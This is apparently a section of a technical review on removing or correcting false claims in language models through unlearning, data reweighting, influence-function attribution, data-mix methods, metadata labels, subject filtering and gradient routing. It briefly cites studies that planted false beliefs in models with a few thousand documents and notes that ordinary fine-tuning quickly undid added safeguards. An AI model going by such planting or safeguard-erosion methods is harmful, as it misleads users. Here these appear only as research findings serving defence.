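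Overwriting a false answer with the true one leaves the false answer further behind the model's top answer than unlearning alone does, an advantage that recovery rates don't measure. Suppose unlearning cuts a false answer to 0.1 percent and spreads the rest of the probability over about twenty guesses at about 5 percent each. The false answer then trails the leading guess by ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9, in log probability. If the developer also trains the true answer up to 90 percent, the gap grows to ln(0.9/0.001), or 6.8. Later training that favours the falsehood has to close this larger gap before users see the error again, and until then most of them get the right answer instead of a guess.

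When AltPO's replacement answers are true, the method is hardly unlearning, because it is close to DPO on pairs of true and false answers. PretrainRL combined DPO on such pairs with next-token training to correct real errors. A penalty on the false answer can still help there when the model gives that answer so much probability that the true one's probability cannot rise. A penalty alone is best used for phrases and inventions that have no true counterpart, and the developer should stop it as soon as the false answer becomes rare.

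## Changing how much each training example counts

Unlearning starts from a model that has already been trained on the false text. A developer who still controls the training data can act earlier by making false statements count less and true ones count more. This approach has been very effective at removing whole subjects from models. There is much less evidence that it can correct a false claim, partly because false sentences are hard to find and partly because most weighting methods sort text by source or topic, not by whether it is true.

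### The weighted loss

Data reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a number w_i:

L(θ) = Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Ordinary training sets every w_i to 1, and filtering sets some to 0. Repeating an example k times, called upsampling, sets its weight to k. A developer can give an example a fractional weight by scaling down its loss or sampling it less often.

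Suppose the training text contains 90 sentences that say cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and 10 that say it doesn't, in otherwise identical contexts. If each true sentence has weight w_t and each false one w_f, the loss is lowest when

p_true = 10w_t / (10w_t + 90w_f)

and the margin between the two answers is

m = ln(10/90) + ln(w_t/w_f)

The first term is −2.2, so the truth becomes the likelier answer once a true sentence counts more than nine times as much as a false one. There are several ways to get there, and some that fall short:

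| Change to the data | True, weighted | False, weighted | p_true | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% | −2.2 |
| True sentences count 5 times | 50 | 90 | 36% | −0.6 |
| True sentences count 18 times | 180 | 90 | 67% | 0.7 |
| A filter removes 81 false sentences | 10 | 9 | 53% | 0.1 |
| The filter also removes 5 true ones | 5 | 9 | 36% | −0.6 |
| A filter removes 45 false sentences, and true ones count 5 times | 50 | 45 | 53% | 0.1 |

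A filter that removes the same share of true and false sentences does not change the margin. A list of banned words such as "knuckle" and "arthritis" would remove roughly equal shares of true and false sentences.

When an error is consistent, the probabilities real models give to correct and incorrect answers reflect how often each appears in training fairly closely. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed a single false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models gave the two about equal probability. When 60 percent of the solutions were false, the models gave the false solution higher probability in 72 percent of pairs, and when 80 percent were false, they did so in 90 percent.

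Random errors did less harm than the single false rule. When each problem had one correct solution and four different random errors, the model gave the correct solution 36 percent of the probability, although it made up only 20 percent of the solutions. A myth is the same false claim wherever it appears, so it resembles that rule, and a developer shouldn't expect training to favour the truth without help.

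Giving a small source far more weight than its natural share means repeating it, and *LinMix* (2026) notes that repetition brings diminishing returns after a few passes. A modest increase in weight may also have no effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 1.28 million invented biographies into web text. A 410-million-parameter model memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30 percent of the training text, but about 80 percent of the facts in them at 40 percent. With a smaller set of biographies at a 20 percent share, a 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each one about 3,000 times.

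Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers its total loss most, which excludes biographies that appear below a certain frequency. This threshold falls as models grow, and a few hundred corrections take far less room than a million biographies, so the threshold may rarely matter when correcting a large model. They also found that training on a random subset of the biographies or adding shorter versions of them can get around the threshold. Both methods make each remaining fact appear more often.

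### Finding the examples behind an error

A developer has to find false sentences before reducing their weight. Searching for a phrase misses rewordings. *LMEnt* addresses this problem with a training corpus in which every mention of a person, place or other entity is labelled. Influence functions instead estimate which training examples pushed the model towards a given answer, however those examples are worded.

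The derivation, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set out in *Under the Influence*, starts by giving one training example z a little extra weight ε. The trained parameters then minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ) + ε ℓ_z(θ)

At the minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ_z = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_z

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the loss on a test answer changes at the rate −∇ℓ_testᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_z. Removing z altogether means setting ε to −1/n, which raises the test loss by about

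ΔL_test ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ_testᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

A positive result means that z supported the test answer. To trace the arthritis myth, a developer would compute this for both the false answer and the true one, then subtract the second result from the first. Since the margin m is the loss on the false answer minus the loss on the true one, the difference estimates how much removing z would raise m.

If the margin is the model's only parameter in the example with 100 sentences, the gradient of the loss on a false sentence is p_true, or 0.1, and H is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The estimated increase in the margin from removing one false sentence is then 0.1/(100 × 0.09), or 0.0111, close to the exact value of ln(90/89), or 0.0112. For 81 false sentences, however, the individual estimates add up to 0.9, while the true change is ln 10, or 2.3. A developer who relied on the estimates would conclude that the filter had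 failed, when it had made the truth the likelier answer. This discrepancy matters when many documents repeat an error.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which large models seldom do. And nobody can compute H for a model with 8 billion parameters, since it would have 8 billion rows and columns. Practical methods first compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, then replace H with something simpler:

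- GradSim leaves H out and compares the gradients directly.
- TrackStar estimates H from the average product of the gradients with themselves, which reduces the importance of directions that most texts share.
- K-FAC approximates H one layer at a time, as a product of two smaller matrices.

### How well attribution finds the sources of facts

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reported the largest test so far in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text and stored a compressed gradient for every passage, which took 87 terabytes. They then looked for the sources of 5,415 facts and compared TrackStar, the method they developed at Google DeepMind, with two search methods that don't use the model.

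| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step on a retrieved passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, and TrackStar was much better at finding passages that change the model's predictions. The last column favours TrackStar somewhat, because it measures the effect of a gradient step and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients. The column also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of having left it out.

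Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact. Some mentioned only the answer, and others seem to have supported a guess. For example, when the question was where someone had died, one such passage was a page about a different person with the same Ethiopian first name.

The test most relevant to correcting errors used 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. TrackStar found a passage supporting the wrong answer for 28.5 percent of them. Many of these "wrong" answers were also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key said comedian. In most other cases, the top passages only partly matched the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. Attribution can therefore help distinguish learned errors, which should have supporting passages, from gaps in knowledge.

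Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a model needs the sentences that state a fact in order to learn it. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and a second one on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. The first model got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the second got only 261 of those wrong. The second model may have got some of the others right because the filter missed a wording, or because the answer could be guessed from a list of candidates. Still, deleting every sentence that states a myth might not stop a model from learning it.

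They then used the three influence methods to look for the deleted sentences for the facts that had disappeared. At best, 26 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35 percent for a model trained on a different corpus. With K-FAC, about two thirds mentioned only one half. These models were tiny by current standards, but results for larger ones are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a supporting document ranked in the top 500 for only 30 to 55 percent of facts. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also reported poor performance across several tasks.

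A ranker trained to find the source of a model's answer does somewhat better than general search. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued pretraining nine models on invented encyclopaedia articles, then tried to find the article behind each answer. Their ranker put the right article in its top ten 52.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for the best search method. This task is more clear-cut than tracing a myth through the web, because each invented article is the only source of its facts.

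A developer looking for the sources of a known error should probably start with keyword search, then use influence scores to look for sources the search missed. Only retraining, at least of a small model, can confirm that removing those sources removes the error.

### Automatic weights for whole sources

Weighting single sentences is impractical for trillions of tokens, so developers usually set one weight for each source or type of text. DoReMi, from 2023, was an influential way to choose these weights automatically. *DataFlex* (2026) describes its three steps:

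1. Train a small reference model on the natural mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model. Wherever its loss on a source exceeds the reference model's, raise the weight of that source.
3. Average the weights over this second run and use them to train the large model.

The second step multiplies each weight by exp(η × excess loss), then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two sources start at 0.5 each with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, and η is 1, the new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The losses are noisy, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights can swing widely and that reaching a stable mix may therefore require much of the training data.

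RegMix, a later method, trains hundreds of small models on different data mixes and fits a regression that predicts the result of any other mix. *RegMix-D* (2026) lets the mix change during training. On a target model with 1 billion parameters, it did better with 128 small models than RegMix did with 512. *CausalMix* (2026) treats choosing a mix as a causal inference problem, and *LinMix* treats it as a problem of attributing a model's performance to its data sources.

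All of these methods search for a mix that lowers the loss or raises benchmark scores. Neither goal is defined in terms of truth, and there is no good evidence on whether the resulting models repeat fewer falsehoods. Results from small test models can also be misleading. Gu and colleagues point out that a source may seem useless because it falls below a small model's memorisation threshold, yet teach a larger model a great deal.

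A single weight per source is also an imprecise way to correct one claim. Suppose that 7 of the 100 arthritis sentences come from an encyclopaedia, which is right in 6 of them, and the other 93 come from forums, which are right in 4. If the encyclopaedia counts k times as much as the forums, the correct sentences outweigh the incorrect ones when 6k + 4 > k + 89, so k has to exceed 17. According to *LinMix*, RegMix allows no source more than 15 times its natural share. Cutting the forums' weight below a seventeenth would also work, but the model would lose almost everything else it could learn from them.

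### Marking where text comes from

A developer can also label the forums instead of discarding them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) places each document's web address in front of it for most of pretraining, then drops the addresses in a final phase so that the model also works without them. In the arthritis example, a model trained this way could learn to give the truth a probability of 6/7, or 86 percent, after the encyclopaedia's address and only 4 percent after a forum's. Without an address, the probability would presumably fall back towards the overall 10 percent. The labels separate the two kinds of text but don't by themselves make the model more likely to follow the accurate one, so the developer also has to put the encyclopaedia's address in the prompt.

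The measured benefits are mostly in efficiency. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Educational quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference, which is discouraging for attempts to tag text as reliable. Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained on artificial languages with labels were worse at working out the nature of a text from a short prompt, which could matter for chatbots because many of the questions they receive are short.

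*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can learn whom to trust from labels alone. The models were fine-tuned on text in which random strings marked some passages as useful. In later fine-tuning, they made more use of new text that carried the marker, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. Developers would want this behaviour, but the data were synthetic, and nobody seems to have shown it with real websites, whose reliability is messier. When Slocum and colleagues planted beliefs in models, attributing them to famous institutions made no difference, which points the other way.

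Models prefer some sources over others when two texts in the prompt disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that these preferences often differ from the ones models give when asked directly. But this result is about how models use text in the prompt, and it provides little evidence about which sources shape a model's parameters in training.

### Filtering out a whole subject

The best evidence on filtering comes from work on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

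The strict filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase and 9.4 percent in the last phase. The milder filter removed 5.0 percent in the last phase. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much compute as training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, but their tests covered general knowledge and everyday reasoning, not the subject matter of the harmless papers that the strict filter had removed.

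When the filtered models completed answers about the removed subject without a list of options, they did no better than chance. Even after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about that subject, their accuracy stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid two safeguards researchers had added to finished models.

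A correction is unlikely to be as durable, because removing one myth leaves the model's other knowledge of joints in place, whereas removing a whole subject also removes the background needed to relearn any part of it. Relearning the myth might take little data, since Slocum and colleagues needed only a few thousand documents to plant a single false claim. Word lists also match both a myth and its debunking, so a filter like this one would leave a model ignorant about knuckle cracking rather than correct its belief.

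The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt contained the relevant passage. This weakness of the method is dangerous when the subject is pathogens, but it would be useful for corrections, because a model that had never read a myth could still use a true document from a search.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for habits. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien's group suggests that precise knowledge has to come from a small set of documents, while a habit can arise without any particular text.

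### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter has to find nearly all the relevant text. An alternative is to let the model read everything but control which parameters each example can change. This extends the weighted loss by giving example i a separate weight w_ij for every parameter j:

θ_j ← θ_j − η Σ_i w_ij ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_j

Filtering out a training example sets its weight to zero for all parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced setting the weight to zero for only some parameters, so that chosen knowledge collects in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

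In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a few parameters in each layer and sorted the training text into three groups. Text on the unwanted subject updated only the reserved parameters. Text that was clearly about something else ran through the model with those parameters switched off, so that the model learned to work without them. Text they couldn't confidently place in either group trained the whole model normally. At the end, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

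They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general ability, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained with either a mild or a strict filter. Reaching a given level of general ability took about 5 percent more compute. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology fully, the same as after strict filtering. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activity, needed 13 million.

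It can work even when some of the text is unlabelled. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject seems to update mainly those parameters. Missing labels are also the main obstacle to removing a myth, as Goel and colleagues showed in experiments where only some of the bad data had been identified.

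In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module. In their main experiment, the text also updated the shared parameters half the time, which helps the model learn the subject but isolates it less. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

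With models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out, and the gap between models with and without the subject widened with size. The researchers also tested both methods with only half the data labelled. They measured how much of a removed subject remained by the fraction of ordinary training that would produce the same loss. The fraction was 0.85 after filtering and 0.60 after GRAM, so GRAM removed more, but the model kept much of its ability to predict the subject. Part of that ability is general language skill, which no method would remove.

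Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model. The researchers haven't tested how it interacts with the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Neither study tried to remove false claims while keeping true ones on the same subject. A developer could route text from unreliable sources into a module and delete it after training, but true and false statements about arthritis share so much vocabulary that the module might absorb both. Roland and colleagues mention a concurrent method by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates individual facts, which is closer to what correcting a false claim requires.

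### When it is too late to change the weights

All the methods for pretraining affect only models that haven't been trained yet. To apply new example weights from the start, a developer has to repeat pretraining, which costs far more than correcting a model by fine-tuning.

A developer can instead reweight the data in a later stage. Giving the false sentences a weight of zero at that point stops the model from learning them again, but it doesn't reverse what the model has already learned from them. If the new data doesn't cover the subject, the old answer will probably stay, as it did in Tian and Rizoiu's replay test.

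The new data therefore has to include true sentences, preferably without false ones. Suppose, as in the earlier one-step calculation, that the two answers share all the probability and η is 0.1. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 10 percent, training on true sentences alone makes the two answers equally likely after about 15 steps. The filtered mix of 10 true sentences to 9 false ones takes about 65 steps, even though a model trained on that mix from the start would have learned the right answer. PretrainRL goes further than giving false sentences a weight of zero and actively lowers the probability of the false answer.

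The later stage's settings also limit what it can change. LoRA's added matrices have to outweigh the old answer wherever it appears, and an output penalty also works against the new weights.

A developer can use a list of known errors to create corrective data for the current model and to guide filtering and weighting of the training data for the next one. Changing the next model's data adds very little to the cost of a training run that the company was going to pay for anyway.
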